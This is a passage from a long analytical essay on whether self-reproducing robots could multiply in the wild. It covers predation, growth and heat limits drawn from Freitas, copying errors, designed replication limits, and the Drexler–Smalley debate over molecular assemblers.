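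A reader called djbinder replied with a passage from the technical report behind the *Science* paper. The nematode *C. elegans* uses dozens of different enzymes to digest bacteria, and would need new versions of a great many of them to digest mirror bacteria. According to the technical report, nematodes are unlikely to evolve these even in millions of years. The reader added that converting amino acids is useless until something has broken down the mirror proteins, and that the fats in bacterial membranes do have a handedness. The post's author then added a note pointing to this reply, which seems to be the stronger argument as far as animals are concerned.

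Cooper and Sweere also point out that mirror bacteria would be surrounded by mismatched food from the first day, so any mutant that could use it would have a large advantage. Predators would benefit from digesting mirror bacteria only once the bacteria were already common. Wild robots would have the same head start, since no animal gains from being able to eat something it never meets.

Another commenter on the post asked whether plankton-eating animals would be less likely to swallow mirror microbes because they couldn't digest them. The animals might well swallow the microbes anyway, as fulmars do with plastic. Some of the swallowed microbes would die and others would pass through unharmed, so being indigestible is only partial protection.

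The argument that mirror bacteria are dangerous has come mostly from one circle of scientists. Vaughn Cooper co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2026 primer, and Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. David Relman, who also signed the 2024 paper, warned of possible "widespread extinctions" at a microbiology meeting in 2025, as The Scientist reported in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, a review that gives more space to possible benefits, says that discussion so far has concentrated on dangers and that the bacteria's behaviour in laboratories and clinics is uncertain.

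Mirror bacteria and metal robots would be hard for other organisms to eat because they are chemically different, but for the same reason they would find little around them that they could eat. A rabbit can live on grass, and a fox can eat the rabbit, because all three are chemically similar. A fox couldn't eat a steel robot, but the robot would have to find and smelt its own iron. If engineers made robots from sugars and proteins to avoid the smelting, other organisms would be able to eat them.

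### People as predators

People have hunted many animals for something other than food, including elephants for ivory, whales for oil and beavers for fur. Chris Darimont and his colleagues estimated in 2015 that people take adult fish at up to 14 times the rate of other predators in the sea. A wild robot would contain copper, magnets, batteries and solar panels, all of which people want. At roughly the mid-2020s price of $10,000 a tonne, 50 kilograms of copper would be worth $500, and working parts would be worth more.

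People already seize robots that work far from their owners, and they are a greater danger to robots at sea than sharks are. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. In August 2022 an Iranian ship towed a Saildrone in the Persian Gulf and let it go when the US Navy approached. A few days later another Iranian ship lifted two more out of the Red Sea. Iran gave them back, but US officials said their cameras were missing.

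Some people attack robots for no material gain. HitchBOT, a talking robot that relied on strangers for lifts, crossed Canada in 2014. Vandals in Philadelphia tore it apart in August 2015, two weeks into its trip across the United States. In June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles burned several driverless Waymo taxis. Dražen Brščić and his colleagues watched children block, kick and hit a robot in a Japanese shopping centre, and wrote software to steer it away from groups of small children and towards adults.

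Unlike natural predators, people wouldn't depend on robots for food, so they could keep removing them even after the robots became rare. People can also decide to wipe out a species and pay hunters to do it. Robots near a town would probably lose their panels to salvagers within weeks. But salvage is profitable only where the parts are worth more than the journey costs, so robots in a remote desert or far out at sea might be safe for years.

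### Robots that take parts from other robots

Another robot would be a wild robot's best source of motors and computer chips. Columbia's Truss Link robots, which grow by absorbing loose modules, show the idea on a small scale. Other robots could therefore be the only predators able to get everything they need from a robot.

Nearly all the published work on such predators concerns space probes. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) tests one answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. A single civilisation could fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes in perhaps ten million years, so some should have reached us. The proposed answer is that copying errors may have turned a few probes into predators, which then ate the rest. Forgan thinks this is plausible because dismantling another probe probably takes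 less energy than making a copy from raw materials.

He simulated 500 stars, each with its own populations of predators and prey, and let probes travel between neighbouring stars. If we leave out the travel, the populations at one star follow the equations

dR/dt = bR(1 − R/K) − aRP

dP/dt = cRP − mP

R is the number of prey and P the number of predators, both in thousands. The prey population grows at rate b until it approaches K, the largest number the star's resources can support. Predators destroy prey at rate a, turn them into new predators at rate c, and die at rate m. If no prey are left, the predators die out, because in this model they can't use raw materials.

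In his main runs, Forgan set b at 0.6, a at 1.333, K at 20, and both c and m at 1, with time in millions of years. The populations rose and fell before settling. They balance when R equals m/c, here about 1,000 prey per star, with about 430 predators. He also varied the prey's growth rate, the resources and the amount of travel between stars. Some populations then kept oscillating, but large numbers of prey always survived. He told Universe Today that this was true however "hungry" he made the predators.

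Forgan concludes that predators can't explain why we see no probes. Without predators, each star in his model could have supported 20,000 prey, and predators reduced that number by 95 per cent. That still leaves too many probes to go unnoticed, but it would be a huge reduction in robot pests on Earth. The exact percentage means little, since he chose the rates to illustrate the model and nobody has measured them. He also assumed that stars stayed still, raw materials never ran out and predators never ate one another.

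Wiley (2011) argued in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that predators would never catch up with the probes at the front of an expansion. The original probes spread outwards as fast as they can. A predator appears later, somewhere inside the expanding disc, and also has to stop to copy itself, so it can't overtake the probes at the front, at least while they have new space to move into. On Earth, robots would eventually reach a coast or run out of suitable ground, and predators could then catch them.

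Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, object to the assumption that predators eat only other probes. A mutant that lost the ability to recognise its relatives could probably still mine asteroids. They therefore assume that predators also grow from raw materials, and do so faster than they die, so their numbers increase even when prey are scarce. In their worked example, the original probes start to decline once the number of predators passes about 2 in the model's units, and never recover. The predators replace them and spread just as fast, so predation kills off the original design without reducing the total number of machines.

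The outcome on Earth would therefore depend on what the predators could make for themselves. A robot that could do everything except make chips might steal them, but each theft would leave one fewer robot elsewhere, so stealing couldn't increase the total number of robots. Robots that could make all their own parts would behave more like those of Chen and colleagues, and could thrive with or without prey.

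Predators of this kind might never appear by accident, because a standard-replicator's controller could check each copy of the program and reject any with mistakes. But people could build hunting robots deliberately. Freitas proposes defensive nanorobots for use against a cloud of airborne replicators, each carrying a piece of a very fine net. He estimates that together they would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day if each of a million launch sites released 88 kilograms of them.

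Freitas's hunters wouldn't copy themselves. A factory would build them in advance, so they could use all their energy for hunting, while their prey would also need energy to reproduce. Freitas adds that destroying a complex machine usually takes less material, energy and skill than building one. This would also be true of a one-tonne robot in a forest, which a person could disable with a crowbar.

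## How much a lack of predators would speed their spread

Robots eventually wear out even if nothing attacks them, so a lack of predators could speed up a population's growth only if the robots copy themselves faster than they break down.

### Copying, breaking down and predation

Suppose that each robot makes a copy every T years on average and lasts L years before it breaks down. Predators destroy robots at a rate p per year. If p is 0.5, for example, a robot that never broke down would last two years on average before something destroyed it. The population then grows at a yearly rate of

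r = 1/T − 1/L − p

and each robot makes, on average,

(1/T) / (1/L + p)

copies in its lifetime. If this number is above one, r is positive and the population doubles every 0.69/r years. Here are three cases in which a copy takes one year:

| L (years) | p (per year) | r (per year) | Copies per lifetime | Doubling time | 100 robots after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 3 | About 1 year | 62 million |
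| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.2 | About 4 years | 2,800 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Never | 100 |

Predators make an enormous difference in the first two cases. In the third there are no predators, but the number of robots doesn't grow because they break down as fast as they copy themselves. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) gives the same rule for space probes, which keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail.

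Predators stop the growth if p is greater than 1/T − 1/L. For robots that copy themselves every year and last three years, that threshold is 0.67. If robots take ten years to copy themselves and last twelve, their numbers grow so slowly that predators could stop the growth by destroying one in 60 each year. A lack of predators therefore makes the most difference to robots that can barely replace themselves.

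The first robots in the wild might well be like that, though nobody knows how long a robot that mines and smelts would last. The rover Opportunity worked on Mars for 14 years, but it never had to build anything, and EcoBot-III's pump broke after a week.

In the model, a new robot copies itself at the full average rate from the moment it starts work, so some robots finish a copy within weeks. Growth is slower if every copy takes a full year and an unfinished copy is lost when its builder breaks down. In that case, 1/T in the formula becomes 0.69/T. The first population in the table then doubles every 1.9 years, the second shrinks by about 13 per cent a year, and the third also shrinks.

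The model also ignores ageing, seasons and luck. Luck matters when there are only a few robots, because the first one may break down before it makes a copy. If copying and destruction happen at random at the rates in the table, a line that starts with one robot has a one in three chance of dying out if there are no predators, and a five in six chance if there are.

Predators affect how fast the robots spread less than they affect the growth rate. In 1951 J. G. Skellam modelled an invading species as a population that multiplies while its members wander at random. The population's edge advances at a speed of 2√(rD), where r is the growth rate and D measures how widely the members wander. In the table, removing the predators makes r four times as large, so the robots would spread twice as fast.

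### What would slow them without predators

The model also lets the population grow forever, but solar robots would compete for sunny ground. If each one-tonne robot needs about 400 square metres of panels to make a copy in a year, a square kilometre has room for about 2,500. A population that started with one robot and doubled every year would fill it in just over 11 years.

After that, only the robots at the edge would find free ground. If the edge moves outwards at a steady speed, the area inside it, and so the population, grows with the square of time. The population would take about four years to double from year 10 and about eight years to double from year 20.

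Plant-eating robots would run short of energy sooner. Freitas puts the usable energy in the plants on typical land at about 100 megajoules per square metre. At EATR's projected efficiency and NASA's energy figure, the plants on a square kilometre would supply enough energy to build between 7 and 28 one-tonne copies. The robots would then have to move on or wait for the plants to grow back.

Scarce materials make T longer. On the Moon, for example, a one-tonne robot might have to process 750 tonnes of copper-poor soil to make each copy, which would take about a year at two tonnes a day.

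The supply of imported parts limits the robot population. If s computer chips arrive each year and each robot needs one, the number of robots levels off at s/(1/L + p), where L is a robot's average life in years without predators and p is the yearly rate of loss to predators. With 100 chips a year and a three-year life, the population levels off at 300 robots without predators and 120 if p is 0.5.

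People who remove robots add to p. To stop the fastest-growing population in the table, they would have to catch robots so quickly that a robot that never broke down would last only 18 months on average before being caught.

### Freitas's hungry nanorobots

Freitas's 2000 paper studies unchecked replication in much more detail, though it concerns nanorobots that turn living things into copies of themselves, a process he calls "ecophagy". He estimates that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants could convert the whole biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

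Even without predators, several things would slow the replicators' spread. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single place would need about a month to reach the whole Earth, although 10,000 evenly spaced releases would cut this to six hours. Living things contain little sulphur, and collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Plants would also grow back, so the replicators might have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year to outpace this regrowth.

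Freitas regards waste heat as a tighter limit than any of these. He assumes that building a kilogram of nanorobots releases about 100 megajoules. The Earth can only get rid of this heat by warming up and radiating more into space, so the last doubling of the population takes at least

t = E / (cT⁴ − S)

Here E is the heat released during that doubling, S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and cT⁴ is the heat the Earth radiates at an absolute temperature T (not the copying time T). If the Earth warms by 4°C, t is about 20 months. If it warms to the boiling point of water, t is about 12 days, but any further warming would boil the living things that the replicators eat.

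The replicators would need the 20 months to stay near the threshold of detection, since Freitas chose 4°C as roughly the warming that climatologists would notice at once. The heat limit also depends on the replicators being inefficient. If they released only a thousandth as much heat, the last doubling could take less than 20 minutes without boiling water, but Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

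He also considers four indirect routes to the same disaster:

- **Gray plankton** would multiply on the seabed, using methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, and then come ashore to eat living things.
- **Gray dust** would float in the air, build itself from the gases there and block out the sun.
- **Gray lichens** would make themselves from rock, using sunlight. They would need at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things.
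- In **malicious ecophagy**, replicators would multiply quietly and then stop copying themselves in order to destroy as much life as they could.

Freitas concludes that people could detect the replicators early enough to respond in every case if they kept a close watch. He recommends continuous infrared monitoring by satellite, research into defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators out of non-biological parts. He also thinks replicators that could eat the whole biosphere are very unlikely to arise by accident.

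The dust is the hardest case for Freitas's conclusion. He estimates that it could dim sunlight by a detectable 1 per cent after 1.85 days and block it completely about three and a half hours later. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but the defenders would still need a fleet of nanorobots ready to launch. Total darkness would at least slow the dust's growth, which would stop being exponential because the particles would shade one another. Freitas calls this the "opacity brake".

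### What this means for larger robots

Metre-sized robots couldn't copy themselves in 100 seconds or drift on the wind, and the heat limit would hardly affect them. At NASA's figure of 540 gigajoules per copy, a one-tonne robot that copies itself once a year uses about 17 kilowatts on average. It would take nearly 600 billion such robots to release the heat that Freitas associates with 4°C of warming. Solar-powered robots would add even less heat, since most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway.

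Freitas's conclusion about detection is stronger for large robots than for his own nanorobots. They would multiply over years, and anyone who walked past could see them. His points about scarce elements and shading also apply at any size, as does his rule for how many defenders people would need. Defenders that don't copy themselves can hold a population steady if

mass of defenders ≥ (time to destroy one replicator / time it takes to copy itself) × mass of replicators

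If a robot needs a year to copy itself, and a hunter of about the same mass takes a day to find and disable one, then one hunter can hold back 365 robots. In a remote desert, where finding each robot might take a month, one hunter could hold back only 12.

### Copying errors and evolution

All this assumes that a robot's descendants work as well as it does. If the program describing the robot changed slightly from copy to copy, the population could evolve. Most changes would be harmful or have no effect, but a few might shorten T, lengthen L or make the robot harder to find. Suppose one robot in a million has a change that raises r by 0.1 and passes it on to its copies. In about 140 years, there would be as many robots with the change as without it. A change that switched off a built-in limit on copying could spread much faster.

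Error correction could prevent most of this. A parent can calculate a checksum, a number that depends on the whole program, and recopy the program if the child's checksum differs. An error-correcting code stores extra information that lets the machine repair mistakes. The simplest kind stores every bit three times and uses the majority value.

For example, suppose that copying gets one bit in a billion wrong. NASA estimated that the description of its lunar factory would take 272 billion bits, so each new factory would inherit about 272 mistakes. If the factory stored three copies of every bit, a mistake would survive only where at least two of the three were wrong. That happens to about three bits in a billion billion, so fewer than one factory in a million would inherit a mistake. This works only if the errors are independent, since a faulty copier might spoil all three copies of a bit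 in the same way.

Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose error-correcting codes for this purpose in self-replicating machines on the Moon. Guidelines published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, reproduce them in their survey.

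Robots can also deteriorate even if their programs stay perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy. If an inaccurate lathe makes the parts for the next lathe, the next one may be worse. Living cells face the same problem because ribosomes, which build proteins, are partly made of proteins. Their error rate levels off if they are accurate enough, but otherwise it rises with each generation until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which biologists call an "error catastrophe".

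Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which a machine's condition after n generations is

S = qⁿ

and the time it needs to make a copy is

k / (S − S_d)

where S_d is the condition at which copying becomes impossible. In his example, each generation loses 5 per cent of its function and S_d is 10 per cent, so copying stops after 45 generations.

If we apply these numbers to robots that last three years and need one year for the first copy, a copy takes slightly more than three years by the 19th generation without predators, so the robots can no longer replace themselves. With predators at a p of 0.5, they reach that point in the fifth generation. Under these assumptions, a lack of predators gives the robots about 14 more generations of growth.

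Kowald admits that good enough engineering could prevent the catastrophe, but he thinks the builders of space probes wouldn't bother, because greater accuracy takes more time and equipment, and they would die long before distant generations of probes reported back. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* replies that protecting the stored design prevents errors from building up. But the robots would also have to measure their parts against the design and reject the bad ones.

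This should be possible. Toolmakers, for instance, can grind three metal plates against one another in pairs until all three are flat, without starting with a flat one. A robot in the wild would have to do similar work for every part that needs precision, and the extra checking would lengthen T.

### Limits that designers could build in

Designers could also make sure that robots never multiply in the wild. The Foresight guidelines state that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. They suggest making the machines depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that nature doesn't supply, or on radio instructions, and programming them to stop working on a set date.

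Ellery and Eiben calculate that one lunar machine would become about two million after 13 generations if each machine made two offspring per generation. They propose that people could cut off the supply of salt from Earth, since sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, or the supply of metals, including tungsten and nickel, from a central depot at the lunar south pole. They note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars. It wouldn't work on a beach either, where robots could get salt from the sea.

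A robot could also count its generations and stop copying itself at a set limit. Human cells usually stop dividing after about 50 divisions, because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes get shorter each time. The limit for robots would have to be much lower, since 10 doublings turn one robot into about a thousand and 50 turn it into about a quadrillion. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, finds that such counters are vulnerable to something like cancer. If the counter fails in a single machine, that machine's descendants may have no limit.

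Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, argues that large robots are safer in this respect. An animal's body contains trillions of cells, and almost any of them might start to multiply out of control, but a metre-sized robot is only one replicating unit. He also suggests leaving one step to people, such as shovelling in the raw material or fitting a fuse, or making two kinds of robot, each able to build only the other, so that neither can multiply by itself.

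These limits would protect against accidents. A builder who wanted robots to spread could leave them all out.

### Would anyone build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that any species clever enough to build unchecked replicators would see the danger and decide not to. They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who took the absence of probes as evidence that other civilisations don't exist. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports Sagan and Newman's calculation that the descendants of one probe could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years.

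Letters to *Physics Today* in 1982 had already raised similar worries. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, they warned that self-replicating machines would be ravenous and that radiation might change their programs.

The two-million-year figure depends on very fast copying. Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher replication rate than Tipler did. The figure also requires growth to stay exponential across the whole Galaxy, but probes in the middle would use up the nearby material, leaving only those at the edge with room to multiply, as with the solar robots.

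Tipler accepted that probes might mutate, but argued that engineers could design them so that any faulty copy would be stillborn. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* adds a comparison with cancer. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. The cells of a human body go through about 100,000 times as many divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) calls this comparison unfair because a probe is far more complicated than a cell. The objection seems right, since replicating a probe would involve copying many parts and a lot of software, any of which could go wrong.

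Even if the danger is real, Sagan and Newman's conclusion holds only if every civilisation refrains from building such probes. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* doubts that fear of mutations would stop them all. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that people built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons despite the danger to themselves. On Earth, too, restraint could fail because of a single careless or malicious builder.

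Ellery thinks self-replicating machines would be so useful that people are unlikely to give them up. But a builder can get most of the benefit from machines that depend on deliveries or stop on command. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that a civilisation could expand through space without unconstrained replication, though it calls Sagan and Newman's objection important. Their usefulness is therefore a good reason to expect self-replicating machines in mines and factories, but a much weaker reason to expect anyone to build ones that can live in the wild.

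## Why molecular nanotechnology might have to come first

Anyone who did want robots to multiply in the wild would have to decide what to build them with. Some people think that furnaces and machine tools could never do the job, so the builder would have to wait for molecular nanotechnology. That could mean any of three things:

- Self-reproducing robots are impossible without molecular nanotechnology.
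- They are possible without it, but so large, slow and expensive that nobody will build them.
- Engineers could build them with either technology, but molecular machines will manage it sooner.

These claims need different evidence. A single colony of ordinary machines that reproduced itself from soil would disprove the claim of impossibility, even if it cost a trillion dollars and took a century. The claim about cost could be true today and false in fifty years if automation gets much cheaper. The claim about timing is a forecast that depends on both how soon chemists can build a first assembler and how fast assemblers would work.

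Self-reproducing robots would be impossible without molecular nanotechnology only if some law of nature stopped large machines from copying themselves, and nobody seems to have proposed one. Von Neumann's scheme of constructor, copier and tape doesn't depend on size. Even Hall, who prefers molecular machines, calls NASA's plan for a self-copying factory a useful line of inquiry, and his main objection is that it is very complex. The serious disagreement is therefore about difficulty and time.

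### How an assembler would work

Freitas and Merkle quote a 1991 description in which Drexler compares an assembler to a factory robot's arm. The arm holds a tool loaded with a few atoms, much like a rivet gun loaded with a rivet. It presses the tool against the workpiece, and the atoms bond to the workpiece and detach from the tool. The arm then pulls the spent tool back through a tube down its middle, a fresh tool comes up the tube, and the arm moves to the next site. Drexler expected an arm to do this about a million times a second. Heat keeps molecules jittering, which might make a floppy arm touch the wrong place, so he designed the arm to be short and thick.

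Drexler thought a stiff arm could limit mistakes to one in a trillion operations. At that rate, about one in a million parts with a million atoms each would contain an error. He also said that large products would have just "a few atoms out of place", which is too optimistic. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so about 50 trillion of them would be in the wrong place. A machine of that size would have to keep working despite many faulty parts.

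A single arm would also be too slow. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would need more than a trillion years to build a kilogram of material. Making useful amounts would take enormous numbers of arms, which is why Drexler wanted assemblers to build more assemblers.

In 1992 Drexler published a design for a desktop factory. Small organic molecules would enter it in solution, and the first machines would sort them and turn them the right way round. Fixed machines called mills, each repeating one operation, would then join the molecules into blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Arms would join these blocks into bigger ones, and larger arms would combine those, through ten stages in all. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of products in about an hour.

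If the molecular factory could make all its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour. With unlimited supplies, one factory would become about 17 million in a day, while NASA's lunar factory would need a working year to double once. Nobody has built a molecular factory, so these figures are calculations from a design.

### Why copying would be easier

Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, whereas a robot that makes steel bearings has to measure each one because no two are quite the same size. A bond also either forms or doesn't, so small inaccuracies don't build up from copy to copy as they do in Kowald's model. An atom can still bond in the wrong place, but the machine can then reject the part.

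Molecular forces could also help fit parts together. Hall points out that an arm too shaky to place a part exactly could hold it near a matching hollow and let go, and the part would settle into place. With the right shapes, a bolt held up to a threaded hole would screw itself in, because the surfaces attract each other.

The machines would need few raw materials. Drexler and Hall both envision stiff, diamond-like materials made mostly of carbon. A little over two kilograms of dry plants contain a kilogram of carbon, so a robot built this way would have little need to mine scarce metals such as copper. It would still need a chemical works to turn leaves into the pure molecules its tools require.

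Small parts can work quickly because they don't have far to go. If a metre-long arm swings once a second, an arm a millionth as long, with its tip moving at the same speed, can swing a million times a second. Each swing moves far less material, but a kilogram of machinery can contain far more arms. Drexler concluded that shrinking a factory's moving parts by a factor of a million would make each kilogram a million times as productive.

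The greatest advantage of molecular nanotechnology would be that one process could make the structure, the motors and the computers. A chip factory can't make itself, because it produces chips but not the lenses, pumps and pipes it consists of. The nanotechnology company Zyvex used this example in the late 1990s, in a text that Freitas and Merkle reprint, and concluded that an assembler must consist of materials it can handle. Zyvex also blamed the rising cost of chip factories on their inability to make themselves. That seems doubtful, since finer chips also need more precise machines. But an assembler that could make computers would remove the hardest import on Marinko's list.

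Hall sketches how this might work. His motor and gearbox have only a few rigid parts, and he expects the machine that builds them could also build wires and switches into the structure. But each part is built on a small ready-made block of diamond-like material, and people supply the blocks, at least some of the tools and, at first, the instructions. He still calls the system self-replicating because his definition allows materials, energy and control to come from outside. A robot in a forest would have to make the blocks and tools itself.

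### A simple replicator and a complex one

Hall compares two imaginary replicators to find out how complicated a molecular replicator should be. The simple one is a single arm with a receiver for broadcast instructions. It carries out a million instructions a second, but placing an atom takes about 10,000 of them, so it places only 100 atoms a second. The complex one has about 100 mills, each making one kind of part, such as gears or bearings, with conveyors and arms to put the parts together. Each design has to multiply until its copies can together place 10²⁰ atoms, or about two milligrams of carbon, a second.

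| | Simple replicator | Complex replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 million atoms | 2 trillion atoms |
| Atoms placed per second | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Time to copy itself | 28 hours | 2 milliseconds |
| Doublings needed | 60 | 17 |
| Total time | 69 days | 34 milliseconds |

The complex replicator is 200,000 times as large, but it copies itself 50 million times as fast. The time to make a copy is

g = s / (n × a)

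where s is the number of operations needed to build one replicator, n is the number of units working in it, and a is the number of operations each unit does per second. Fitting a second identical arm doubles n but also roughly doubles s, so g stays the same. A specialised mill is simpler and faster than an arm, so it raises n × a by more than it raises s.

A single simple replicator would need over 600 years to build the first complex one by itself. Hall therefore lets the simple replicators multiply first. If they double k times before they switch to the complex machine, and that machine needs S operations, the whole job takes

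k + S / (s × 2ᵏ)

generations. This is shortest when the combined size of the replicators, s × 2ᵏ, reaches about 69 per cent of S. In his example, that means 17 doublings. After 472 hours there are 131,072 simple replicators, and they finish the complex machine in another 42 hours, about three weeks after the start.

A series of designs, each somewhat more complex and twice as fast to copy as the last, would be quicker still. The first step would take about 100 hours, the next 50 and the next 25, so the whole series would take at most 200 hours. Hall concludes that the real delay would be the time people need to design the machines.

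Hall was deliberately looking at extremes, and the fast extreme is probably unreachable. After their 17 doublings, the complex replicators would together weigh about five micrograms. If building a kilogram releases 100 megajoules of heat, as Freitas assumed for his nanorobots, they would give off about 260 watts, enough to vaporise them unless something carried the heat away. Hall expected supplies of energy and materials to limit the fastest designs. But even if his complex replicator were a billion times slower, it would copy itself in about three weeks, much faster than NASA's factory.

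All these schedules start from a simple replicator already built by hand. Hall's figures therefore give good reason to think that molecular machines would multiply faster than ordinary ones, but they don't show which kind will exist first.

### The argument from life

Every organism that reproduces in the wild builds itself with molecular machines. The best known is the ribosome, which reads genetic text three letters at a time and adds the matching amino acid to a growing protein. In a fast-growing bacterium, it adds about 20 a second. Large animals depend on ribosomes as much as bacteria do. An elephant calf starts as a single fertilised cell, whose descendants build the calf from food rather than from ready-made body parts. Nothing has ever reproduced in the wild any other way, so robots might have to build with molecular machines too.

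All known species replicate using molecular machinery, but this is weaker evidence that robots must do the same than the number of species suggests. All known life seems to descend from a common ancestor, so the millions of species amount to one example. Evolution also had to start with molecules because there were no tools to build with. Engineers have more choice, and can use designs that evolution didn't. For example, airliners fly without flapping their wings, unlike every animal capable of powered flight.

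Life shows that molecular construction works, as Hall argues. An alga a hundredth of a millimetre across gets everything it needs from water, air and sunlight, and can double in a day. No design for a larger machine comes close. This makes it reasonable to expect reproduction to be easier for small machines, but it doesn't show that molecular machines are necessary.

The argument also depends on whether living cells count as molecular nanotechnology. The usual definition requires mechanical control, but amino acids reach a ribosome by drifting through water, and the ribosome keeps the ones that fit. Drexler took inspiration from biology but called his own approach mechanical.

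Life has filled the Earth with replicators. If cells don't count as molecular nanotechnology, then replicators can spread without it. If cells do count, the technology has existed for more than three billion years and people are already modifying it. Either way, life doesn't show that engineers must develop Drexler's assemblers before anything can reproduce in the wild.

Engineered cells might be a shorter route. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and his colleagues made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. They designed its genome on a computer, built it chemically and put it into an existing cell. The new bacterium divides about every three hours. But it needs a rich broth, because the researchers removed many of the genes that let bacteria make their own nutrients or cope with harsh conditions. A robot with simpler machinery likewise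 needs more parts that it can't make itself.

A robot that grew from engineered cells could reproduce without a chip factory or a furnace, but other organisms could eat it.

### Smalley's doubts

If assemblers can't work, there is no point in waiting for them. The best-known person to argue that they can't was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he wrote in *Scientific American*, as quoted by the Foresight Institute, that putting every atom in its place would need "magic fingers". He argued that a reaction involves many atoms close together, and that there isn't room for enough fingers to control them all because the fingers would be made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers and not come off.

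*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two argued about whether such assemblers could work. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the fingers for holding individual atoms that Smalley objected to. An assembler, he said, would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers either.

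Smalley agreed that an assembler could do precise chemistry if it used something like an enzyme. But he said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things can't make steel, copper, aluminium or crystals of silicon. He asked how such a machine would build a radio or a laser. He said that an assembler that used no water would need chemistry that nobody knew, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

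Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules or the angle of approach, or choose another product. He pointed out that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and that an assembler would add control over where each reaction happened.

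Smalley wasn't persuaded. He compared pushing two molecules together to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He said the molecules would react, but usually in the wrong way, and that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Doing better, he argued, would require something like an enzyme, a large group of atoms shaped to guide the reaction.

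Smalley accepted that assemblers could use something like enzymes, but only to argue that such an assembler would be limited to the chemistry of living things. His last letter says that Drexler's kind of assembler can't be built. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, read him generously when it later claimed that he had accepted the use of something like enzymes.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes need liquid water. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov and his colleagues at MIT showed that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. But these enzymes still came from cells and couldn't make copper wire. Drexler's answer about other kinds of chemistry was better, though in 2003 it rested mostly on calculations. Neither man could settle how many reactions would work, because hardly anyone had tried them.

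If Smalley was right that molecular assemblers are impossible, and if self-reproducing robots need them, then nobody will ever build such robots. His objection doesn't show that robots could reproduce without assemblers.

### What chemists can place today

Chemists can now test some of Smalley's doubts. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp needle just above a surface and measures the current between them, which changes steeply with distance. It can image and move single atoms. But researchers seldom know how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged, so they can't be sure which atoms will react with each other.

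Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got around this by effectively turning the microscope upside down. Their probe is a silicon chip with a flat top, and molecules standing on the surface facing it serve as the needles. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage for a body, and two carbon atoms on top, capped with an iodine atom. The researchers use the molecules to image the chip, and they build on the chip itself.

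To use a molecule as a tool, the researchers knock off its iodine cap with a voltage, which leaves a very reactive carbon atom at the top. They line it up with a hydrogen atom on the chip, turn the voltage off, and push the chip and molecule together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When the two are close enough, the hydrogen moves to the carbon and stays there when the chip and molecule separate. The researchers removed a single hydrogen atom this way in 27 of 28 trials.

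In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added carbon atoms to the chip in pairs, using the same kind of molecule. They used a voltage to strip two hydrogen atoms from the chosen spot so that the molecule's two carbon atoms could bond there, then pulled the rest of the molecule away. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They added a second pair to some of these pairs to make chains of four atoms, and also placed nine pairs in the shape of an X. The hardest step they tested, finishing two four-atom chains side by side, worked in 27 of 32 attempts.

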